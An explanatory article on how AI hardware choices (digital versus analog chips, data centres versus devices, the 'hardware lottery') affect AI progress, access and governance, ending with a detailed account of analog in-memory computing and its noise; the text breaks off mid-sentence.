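# Does the choice of hardware shape how AI develops?

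## What are the hardware choices, and what could they change?

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Chips store the weights and do the arithmetic. Most AI chips today are digital, which means they store and process numbers as exact bits. Analog chips instead represent numbers with a continuous physical quantity, such as an electric current or the brightness of a beam of light. A model may run in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips or on a phone with only one or two. The kind of chip and the kind of place together make up the model's hardware substrate.

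Researchers disagree about how much hardware matters. Some hold that the chips available at the time determine which ideas succeed, who can use them and whether a government can monitor AI. Others expect AI's main trends to appear on almost any workable hardware, slightly sooner or later.

### Training, inference and memory

Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Both take a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

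As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies this rule to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It gives 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Among the training runs in the key findings of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, the largest is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Inference also takes a lot of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and research and training used the other half.

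Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass from memory to processor each second, often limits the speed of inference more than arithmetic does. This is because a language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again.

A model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a bandwidth of about 51 gigabytes per second for one module of low-power memory, the type in phones and thin laptops, and 1,638 for one stack of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside data-centre chips. Dividing bandwidth by model size gives a ceiling for a single user of about 3 tokens per second on the low-power module and about 100 on the stack, however fast the processor. A data-centre chip can also carry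 eight such stacks and serve many users with each pass over the weights.

Quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits, raises both limits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model shrinks to 4 gigabytes, and the low-power module could generate about 13 tokens per second. Quantization loses some precision, but often only a little. Patel and Singh report that a method called GPTQ reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

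Faster processors alone do not solve the memory problem. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. By Patel and Singh's figures, fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor itself. Much of the interest in unusual hardware comes from these limits, because a chip that did its arithmetic inside the memory would not have to move the weights at all.

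### Digital or analog, data centre or device

Some analog chips work this way: the physics of the circuit does the multiplying and adding where the weights are stored. The results usually have to be converted back into bits before the rest of the system can use them. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that the converters, calibration and component imperfections can cancel out the energy savings.

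The other choice is where the model runs. A data centre puts many chips in one building or a cluster of buildings, under one owner or operator, and users reach the model over a network. In on-device computing, also called edge computing, the model runs on the user's own phone, computer, car or sensor. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) includes at least one commercial chip for each combination of chip type and location.

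| | Data centre | Device |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU); Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving Computer; Nvidia's Jetson boards for robots |
| **Analog** | Q.ANT's optical accelerator, an early commercial product and the nearest thing to an entry | Mythic's M1076; Aspinity's AML100 |

Nvidia sells digital chips for both data centres and edge devices, so the type of chip does not determine where it is used. Xu and colleagues classify the setting separately from the type of accelerator. In practice, though, each choice affects the other. Ma and Patterson call high-bandwidth memory infeasible in mobile devices, and they think that putting small processors inside memory chips suits phones better than data centres, since a phone runs a smaller model for one person. Those small processors are digital, so "in-memory" does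 not imply "analog". Chips described as "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the brain, can also be digital. IBM's NorthPole, which grew out of a neuromorphic research programme, does digital arithmetic.

The digital data centre is far larger than the other three combinations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, with roughly 16 million of those already running in data centres. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion, which compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s.) In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. Late that month, Epoch AI's map showed 99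 large sites, built around digital chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, held the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that two months earlier, 86 sites accounted for 44% of the world's AI computing.

Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs and self-driving chips out of its Nvidia totals, so they can't be used to calculate data centres' exact share of all AI computing. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, which is only part of what inference needs. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

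Few products belong in the analog row. Reuther and colleagues label only five of the roughly 127 products they cover as analog. Patel and Singh judged in August 2026 that optical and neuromorphic chips were not yet ready for production at the scale of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### Five things that hardware might change

Hardware might affect how fast AI progresses, which kinds of algorithms succeed, who has access to AI, how easily it can be governed, and which risks it poses.

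Hardware most directly affects the pace of AI development. Epoch AI calls the growth of computing "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress", and cheaper or more efficient chips let a developer train a larger model for the same money. But hardware does not fully determine the pace. In the same analysis, Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop suddenly if spending on chips stops growing, because chips would keep improving and companies could continue research with the machines they had.

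Hardware affects algorithms more subtly. A small, well-measured example is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. During inference, the chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, which it has to re-read for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that a text of 128,000 tokens would need a 68.7-gigabyte cache in LLaMA-2 7B, but only 17.2 gigabytes in LLaMA-3 8B, a slightly larger model whose attention design shares parts of the cache. They interpret the whole series of such designs as driven by hardware, and these figures support that interpretation. But these are changes within one family of models, the transformer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for the idea that hardware can determine which family succeeds. That is a larger claim and needs separate evidence.

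Access to AI depends on who owns the computers it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Most other developers and users have to rent computing from such companies or pay for a model that runs on their chips. If a good enough model could run on a laptop, its users would not need these companies' hardware.

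The hardware that concentrates access to AI also makes AI easier to govern. A site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images and building permits. The chips are also concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Laws that impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation rely on large training runs being rare and visible. Regulators would be able to see much less if AI ran on millions of phones or was trained across scattered machines.

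One risk of digital weights is that anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run the model on suitable machines, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3, a model with public weights. Working offline in a controlled environment, it built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart et al.). If the weights existed only in the physical state of one analog device, they would be much harder to copy, but also much harder to inspect or to restore after a fault. Keeping models in a few data centres is also risky because it leaves a great deal of power with the owners.

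### A delay or a lasting difference

Hardware and AI developed together, which is easy to show, but showing that one shaped the other is much harder. A useful test is to ask what would have been different with other hardware, by how much, and for how long.

A large hardware handicap can amount to a short delay. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If AI chips had always done half as much work per dollar, developers could make up the difference at that rate in log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months. Making up a factor of ten would take about 17 months. Slower growth matters more over time because the gap keeps widening. If computation had grown fourfold a year instead of fivefold, developers would have a third as much after five years, putting them about eight months behind. After ten years they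 would be nearly 17 months behind. These estimates are rough because they treat computation as the only thing that matters and assume that nobody spends more to catch up.

A lasting difference is one that remains after the slower path has had time to catch up, such as a family of algorithms that nobody returns to or an industry that a few firms still control. Path dependence can make a difference last, because people build so much around an early choice that it becomes hard to reverse. Railways are a familiar example. Many early British lines set their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width inherited from colliery wagonways. The Great Western Railway chose about seven feet, and its engines proved faster in trials in 1845. But far more track already had the narrower gauge. Parliament made that gauge the standard for most new lines the next year, and the Great Western finished converting its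 own track in 1892. The narrower gauge has lasted ever since, but its effect may be small, as it is not obvious that railways would have done anything very different on the wider one.

Reversing a hardware choice in AI can mean changing both software and chips, and the difficulty varies a lot. Reuther and colleagues estimate that engineers can rework code for a GPU in seconds or minutes, whereas redesigning a chip hard-wired for one computation takes months. Companies have reversed some early choices. About a decade ago, the start-ups Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with fast on-chip memory to avoid using slower external memory. Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon grew too large for the on-chip memory, which forced both companies to add external memory.

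## Has hardware decided which AI ideas won in the past?

Neural networks, the methods behind today's leading AI models, were marginal in AI research for decades. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributed much of the delay in their adoption to computers that ran them badly. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

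### Hooker's argument

The argument begins with the economics of chips. Between 1980 and 2010, general-purpose processors became about a thousand times faster, so the next one could overtake a special chip designed for an unusual task. A new chip also typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. AI researchers had little influence over which chips were built, so they took the available machines as given and judged ideas by how well those machines ran them.

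A method needs a sound algorithm, software to express it and a machine fast enough to run it, and it fails if any of these is missing. Failure can therefore be a misleading test of an idea, because a good idea that lacks a fast enough machine can look just like a bad one.

Hooker's oldest example is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In principle it could have carried out any computation, but Babbage never completed it, partly because the parts needed more precision than he could obtain. Engineers rediscovered its main principles a century later, when they had vacuum tubes that industry had developed for radio and radar.

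Neural networks are the central case. Developers usually train them by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and combined it in 1989 with convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Yet most of the field did not take deep neural networks seriously until the 2010s.

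In the meantime, most researchers used central processing units (CPUs), which handle many kinds of tasks but only a few at once. Neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which are made up of a huge number of small multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a machine that does thousands at once has a great advantage. Some researchers called for such machines in the early 1980s, and others built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. These chips had no shared software and no mass market to pay for further development.

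Video games created the market for graphics chips, or GPUs, which apply the same simple operation to many pixels at once. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs could multiply matrices in the same way. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two GPUs, won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the same approach.

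To show that an idea lost because of hardware, one needs evidence that it would have won on other hardware. Neural networks provide that evidence, because they won once the hardware changed. But hardware explains only part of the delay. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, didn't appear until 2009, and researchers were still finding better ways to train networks with many layers.

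Hooker also describes a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited rival methods based on logical rules. Neural network researchers often had to write their own programs in lower-level languages such as C++.

### The cost of leaving the common path

Since 2012, chip makers have built hardware specifically for neural networks. Hooker argues that this makes the next unusual idea harder to try. Suppose, for example, a special unit makes matrix multiplication s times faster but doesn't speed up anything else. If a program used to spend a share p of its running time on matrix multiplication, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With s = 16, a program that spent 99% of its time on matrix multiplication runs about 14 times faster, while one that spent 50% runs only 1.9 times faster. If these programs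 implement two competing ideas and ran equally fast on the old chip, the first now runs more than seven times as fast as the second.

Chip makers have good reason to widen this gap. Hooker estimates that a chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years, so chip makers design for models that already have customers.

Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. A conventional artificial neuron produces a single number, while a capsule produces a list of numbers meant to describe an object or a part of one, including its position, size and orientation. For each new image, the network works out which parts belong to which wholes.

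*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) reports that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers hand-tune a small set of common operations for these chips, and the capsule operations were not among them. Tools that automatically generate code for new operations were unreliable. Even for an ordinary convolution, after an hour's search, one tool produced code that ran eight times slower than it should have. The best workaround was to rebuild the capsule operations out of standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

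The hardware penalty was real, but it is much less clear that capsule networks would have succeeded without it. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be capsules' main advantage. They also found that the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers, so many capsules stopped working. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, an average of only 5.9 were still active in the fourth layer. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. A faster chip would not fix the fading signal, although it might have helped researchers discover it sooner. Hooker claims only that specialised chips made capsules hard to try, not that capsules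 were the better idea.

### What happened when code moved between chips

Hooker later helped to measure part of this problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023). The study tested how well three popular AI software libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, worked on Nvidia's T4 GPU and Google's third-generation TPU. The researchers took the 20 most-used functions from each library and a random sample of the rest, for a total of 63 to 65 per library, and ran the library's own tests on them. They counted a function as a failure if any of its tests failed.

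| Library | Passed on the GPU | Passed on the TPU | Slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% | 100% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% | 8% |

(The last column covers only tests that ran on both chips.)

PyTorch did worst of the libraries, with 44% of its functions failing partly or completely on the TPU. Of the functions that could be timed on both chips, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. Sorting took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. PyTorch's 20 most popular functions failed at a similar rate, 46%. Across the libraries, the most common cause of failure was that nobody had written a version of the operation for the chip being used.

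The slowdowns probably overstate how much a real project would slow down if it moved. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, in which preparing code and transferring data take up a much larger share of the time than they would in a training run lasting days. The tests also used software versions from 2022 and 2023.

The JAX results suggest a different problem from the one Barham and Isard met. JAX's developers designed it with TPUs in mind, and nearly all of its functions worked on both chips. The TPU could therefore perform most of the operations PyTorch needed, but it lacked some of the software. The largest AI companies, several of which now use more than one kind of digital chip, can afford to pay engineers to write that software, but a university group with an unusual idea often can't. Both chips in the study are also good at matrix multiplication, so the study is weak evidence of how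 hard it would be to move to a radically different machine.

### Why transformers suit matrix chips

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips do best. *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* describes the operation as D ← D + AB, where the chip multiplies two small matrices (blocks of numbers), A and B, and adds the result to a running total, D.

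 Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google all build units for it, according to the same paper (2026), and Nvidia calls its version a tensor core.

Chips multiply matrices efficiently because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, or n operations per number. For n = 4,096, that is 4,096 operations per number, whereas multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only about two. Slides from a Google tutorial at the 2019 Hot Chips conference show that a TPU passes each number through a grid of multipliers, which uses it 128 or 256 times.

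During training, a transformer can process every token of a text at the same time, because the whole text is already known. It stacks the tokens as the rows of a matrix and multiplies that matrix by its weights. Attention is also mostly matrix multiplication:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that the model computes from the tokens, and d is the width of Q and K. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and multiplying by V mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.

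The transformer's main rival was the recurrent neural network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. At each step it computes a new summary from the previous one and the next token, so step 500 can't begin until step 499 has finished. Much of a GPU may therefore stand idle during training. After training, however, a recurrent network needs less memory than a transformer to generate text.

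Other designs fit matrix chips badly for different reasons. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* gives the example of sparse networks, in which most connections are missing. A GPU works best on full matrices, so it tends to spend time multiplying by zeros when it runs a sparse network.

 

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds the example of text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. This example is weaker because many text-diffusion models are transformers.

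### Would recurrent networks have won on other hardware?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, by counting the operations each needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. This count doesn't depend on how fast a chip runs either network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as many to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the amounts of computation developers used in 2017, the gap is about 77 times. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 times for the transformer's gain at large scale.

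These results suggest that the transformer had merits besides its fit with GPUs. But Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, with at most 29 million weights, and they tested a plain one-layer LSTM but none of the recurrent designs developed since.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what would have happened without the hardware handicap. It presents a way to train recurrent networks in parallel on ordinary GPUs. The method treats all the steps as one large system of equations instead of computing them in order. It guesses every value of h at once, then corrects the guesses together using Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation. Each correction takes about log₂ L rounds for a text of L tokens, and three corrections were enough for the networks tested. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 30 rounds instead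 of 1,024 steps.

The method ran up to 665 times faster than going step by step. The team used it to train modified versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a similar design, with 7 billion weights. These models predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. The method would require too much computation with the original versions. Still, recurrent networks seem to have been a workable idea that GPUs held back. There is no sign that they would have beaten transformers on hardware that suited them better, though they might have remained serious competitors.

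### More computation, or the right kind?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) offers a different explanation, arguing that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation eventually beat methods that relied on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of moves, while many researchers were still trying to teach computers how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If Sutton is right, neural networks won largely because they kept improving as computation became cheaper, rather than through luck.

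Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with computation. But computation does not get cheaper equally for every method. Sutton notes that the 1997 chess program used special hardware. A method that can use a trillion matrix multiplications has an advantage only if someone makes chips that do them cheaply. Sutton's lesson explains why methods that scale tend to win, but one such method may get its chance decades before another because the hardware it needs arrives first, as Hooker explains.

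Another objection is that chip makers follow successful ideas. The dates partly support this. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), Nvidia introduced tensor cores with its V100 chip in 2017. That was five years after AlexNet. The transformer also appeared in 2017, and its inventors trained it on an older Nvidia chip, the P100, which had no tensor cores.

Chip makers are still adjusting their designs to transformers. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, matrix multiplication became so fast that softmax began to limit the speed of attention. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that Nvidia then doubled the speed of the units used for softmax in Blackwell Ultra and announced further increases for its next generation, Rubin.

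Programmers adapt transformers to the chips as well. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, computes exactly the same attention, but in blocks small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard software, though the gain varies with the generation of GPU.

Hooker would probably reply that an idea that wins the hardware lottery attracts better chips, which make it more successful still, while its rivals fall further behind without anyone having shown that they are worse. The order of events supports that reply for neural networks as a whole, because their rise began on GPUs that had been designed for games.

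*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues, against Hooker, that successful methods are not arbitrary. On this view, brains and AI systems use the same basic principles of learning, and each adapts them to its own hardware. By its own account, the essay overstates its case for effect. It also acknowledges that methods suited to brain-like chips have received far less attention than those suited to GPUs, which is close to Hooker's complaint.

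Hooker's doubts about scale have held up less well. The 2020 essay likened trying to reach human-like intelligence through ever-larger neural networks to building a ladder to the moon. Since then, developers have kept increasing training computation, and their models have become more capable. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* recounts a later essay in which Hooker still questions whether bigger is better, pointing out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many weights. This is good evidence against judging models by size alone, but not for a neglected alternative, because both models are transformers.

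### What computer architects propose

In 2025, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discussed this question on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects. They describe how researchers now routinely recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications, because anything in that form can use decades of work on chips and software. Nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can take that form. Other kinds of hardware lack software support, so few people use them, and as a result few people write software for them.

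Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the case for a single standard. If everyone uses similar chips, improvements add up faster, and new ideas compete on more equal terms. The danger is that the field may discover a limit of matrix-based methods only after it has stopped developing alternatives.

They favour making specialised chips somewhat more general, which is how GPUs became useful for AI. Nvidia had made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work before AlexNet. This approach would allow modest departures from the transformer but would do less for ideas that need completely different physical hardware.

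### How long the delays lasted

It took about a century for Babbage's ideas to be realized in a working machine. For neural networks, the length of the delay depends on the starting point. AlexNet came 49 years after the first version of backpropagation in Hooker's account, and 23 years after backpropagation was combined with convolutional networks. But it came only five years after the 2007 release of Nvidia's CUDA, which made GPUs much easier to program for general computing. Once suitable hardware was cheap and easy to use, researchers adopted it quickly.

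Past ideas waited so long for suitable hardware partly because few people were paying to shorten the wait. Training computation now grows so fast that it can quickly make up for even a large hardware disadvantage, but only if developers keep investing in the idea. Neural networks lacked that investment in the 1990s and had to wait until sales to gamers had funded the development of graphics chips.

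All these delays affected ideas that eventually succeeded. An idea that never found suitable hardware might not appear in the historical record, so we can't use that record to tell how often hardware has caused ideas to be permanently lost.

The wait for parallel training was shorter for recurrent networks. Six years after the transformer appeared, researchers introduced Mamba, a simplified recurrent design that GPUs can train in parallel. Two years later, Danieli and colleagues found a way to train more complex recurrent networks in parallel. In both cases, a new algorithm made this possible on existing GPUs.

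## How do analog chips run a neural network, and how much energy do they save?

Most analog AI chips multiply matrices, as GPUs and TPUs do, so they suit transformers and developers don't need a new kind of model to use them. Chips built from coupled oscillators are an exception. Unlike a GPU or TPU, an analog chip multiplies and adds with electric currents or charges, inside the memory that holds the weights.

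Recent estimates suggest that analog chips are seven to ten times more energy-efficient than comparable digital chips at multiplying by fixed weights. The saving for a whole language model is smaller, about fourfold for a short text, because some of the work is still done digitally. These estimates come from simulations of inference and don't cover learning on the analog device itself.

### One matrix product on a crossbar

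A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The rows carry the inputs and the columns collect the outputs. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily current flows through it.

To multiply, the chip sets the voltage on each row in proportion to one input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, so their currents add up. The current from column j is therefore

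Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …

which is one entry of a matrix-vector product.

Suppose the chip represents the inputs 2 and 1 as 0.2 and 0.1 volts. It stores each weight as a conductance whose value in microsiemens (µS) equals the weight.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 3 µS gives 0.6 µA | 2 µS gives 0.4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 1 µS gives 0.1 µA | 4 µS gives 0.4 µA |
| Total current | 0.7 µA | 0.8 µA |

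An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column counts every 0.1 microamps as one unit, so the two converters output 7 and 8. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answers: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8.

The advantage grows with the size of the array. With 512 rows and 512 columns, the array does 262,144 multiplications at once but needs only 512 conversions, and none of the weights move. When a matrix is too large for one array, the chip splits it across several and adds their converted results digitally. A conductance can't be negative, so many designs store each weight as the difference between two cells. For example, a weight of −2 could be stored as 1 µS in one cell and 3 µS in the other.

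Several kinds of memory can hold the weights. IBM Research uses phase-change memory, in which electrical pulses make a tiny piece of material more or less crystalline, and so more or less conductive. The start-up Mythic uses flash memory, and others use resistive memory (ReRAM). All three keep their contents when the power is off.

EnCharge AI, a company that grew out of research at Princeton University, adds charges instead of currents. According to Semiconductor Engineering, its chip stores one bit of a weight in each cell of ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM). The cell's result controls whether charge goes onto a small capacitor above it, and connecting the capacitors averages their charges, which amounts to adding them. The size of a capacitor depends mainly on the shape and spacing of its wires, which chip factories control precisely, so this method has much less noise than adding currents.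 But SRAM loses its contents without power, and the array is too small for a whole model, so the chip has to keep loading new weights.

### Where the errors come from

The two-by-two example assumed that everything worked perfectly. In a real array, errors enter at every stage.

The first is programming noise. A chip can't set a conductance exactly, so a cell meant to hold 3 µS might end up at 3.1, and column A would then give 0.72 microamps instead of 0.70. Read noise is a random fluctuation that occurs each time the chip uses a cell, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs.

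Conductances also drift after programming. If every cell lost 5% of its conductance, column A would give 0.665 microamps. The chip can correct a uniform loss by multiplying all the results by the same number, but in practice some cells drift more than others.

The converters add two more kinds of error, clipping and rounding, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A 3-bit converter has eight levels. If they stand for 0 to 7, the converter records column A's 7 correctly but clips column B's 8 to 7, the highest level. If the levels are twice as far apart and stand for 0 to 14, it records column B's 8 correctly but has to round column A's 7 to 6 or 8. The input converters, which turn bits into voltages, have the same problem.

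Language models make this harder because they produce a few extremely large numbers. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, examined the inputs to one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The largest value for the first token of the prompt was 17,616, compared with 9.0 across all the other tokens. A range wide enough for the first token would leave almost no precision for the rest, so they processed that token digitally, once, and stored the result.

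Digital chips also round numbers, but electrical noise rarely affects them, because it takes a large disturbance to turn a 0 into a 1. In an analog chip, every disturbance changes the answer a little. Neural networks can tolerate some of this error. Vishal Sarin, head of the analog start-up Sagence, told Semiconductor Engineering that this kind of arithmetic wouldn't do for a bank account but is "a perfect fit" for deep learning. Random errors in a long column also partly cancel out, so the total error from 512 cells is about 23 times (√512) the error from one, rather than 512 times. Errors that push all the cells the same way, such as those caused by ageing, do not cancel.

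### Restoring the accuracy

The usual remedy is to train the model with simulated analog errors, so that it learns to work despite them. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues (2025) did this for two language models. Karfakis and Gupta summarise the results as average scores on four multiple-choice tests:

| | Normal accuracy | With analog noise | With noise, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
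| Phi-3-mini | 82.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.2% | 38.5% | 45.5% |

Retraining recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in both cases. But it took billions of tokens of training data, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

Karfakis and Gupta looked for a way to avoid retraining. Their method rewrites each layer in a form that gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but suffers less from analog errors. If a layer multiplies an input x by weights W, the method uses the identity

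Wx = Rₒᵀ (Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ) Rᵢ(x − μ) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, and Rₒ and Rᵢ are rotations, which mix a set of numbers without losing information. The array stores the middle bracket, Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ, instead of W, and digital circuits compute the rest of the formula.

Subtracting μ leaves the array to process only the part of the input that changes. The chip calculates the constant part, Wμ, once in advance, without analog error. The rotations spread out large values. For example, if four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, a suitable rotation turns them into 4, 4, 4 and 4. This halves the largest value, so the converter can use finer steps without clipping. Reversing the rotation recovers the original outputs. Rotating the weights similarly stops a few large ones from squeezing all the others into a small part of the conductance range.

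They tested the method on simulated phase-change and resistive memory, with 512-by-512 arrays and 4-, 6- or 8-bit converters. They simulated reading most of the arrays a day after programming, when each weight had an effective precision of about four bits. The models included image classifiers and five language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights.

The largest model, Microsoft's Phi-4, normally scored 74.4% on the four tests. On resistive memory with 6-bit converters, it fell to 27.0%, little better than guessing. The rewritten version scored 72.2%. An image classifier, ViT-B/16, fell from 84.5% to 37.4% and recovered to 82.9% when rewritten. The extra digital work made up less than 1% of all operations.

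Karfakis and Gupta recreated the conditions of the retraining study, and their method scored 78.4% on Phi-3-mini and 42.8% on Llama-3.2-1B. Retraining was slightly more accurate, but the new method required no training.

The method worked best on large models. The smallest models still lost a lot of accuracy, and existing analog chips can hold only small models. Phi-4 would need more than 50,000 arrays of the simulated size, and nobody has built anything close to that. The simulation also covered at most five days after programming. The image classifiers lost no more than 1.7 percentage points of accuracy in that time, but a product has to work for years. Chips can rewrite weights that have drifted, though Semiconductor Engineering reports that worries about ageing still put off potential customers.

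Less noisy memory cells would also help. When Karfakis and Gupta halved the simulated device noise, ViT-B/16 reached nearly its normal accuracy with 8-bit converters without any changes.

### Why converters use so much energy

EnCharge's capacitors remove much of the noise, but the chips still need converters. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) describes the analog-to-digital converter (ADC) as the largest user of energy in such an array, because the useful part of the signal is small compared with the range the converter has to cover.

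Each column in the modelled arrays adds 512 products of numbers between −15 and 15, so the largest possible total is 15 × 15 × 512 = 115,200. A 9-bit converter divides the range from −115,200 to 115,200 into 512 steps of 450 each. But positive and negative products mostly cancel out. If the inputs and weights were spread evenly over their range, a typical total would be only about 1,900 in size, or roughly four steps. A 12-bit converter has steps one-eighth as large, so the same total would be about 34 steps.

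Adding rows makes the problem worse because the possible range grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the typical total grows only with the square root of that number. So an array with four times as many rows needs one more bit to keep the same precision. Using fewer rows would avoid this, but then each conversion would cover fewer multiplications.

The energy needed to convert a signal between analog and digital grows exponentially with the number of bits. At high resolution, where electrical noise is the main limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy. Sarin of Sagence estimated that the company's flash chip would use 1,000 to 10,000 times less current per operation than a conventional design if it didn't need precise converters. With the converters, Sarin said, "we lose an order of magnitude".

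Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use precise converters only where they matter. For each output of a layer, they estimated how much an error would worsen the model's predictions:

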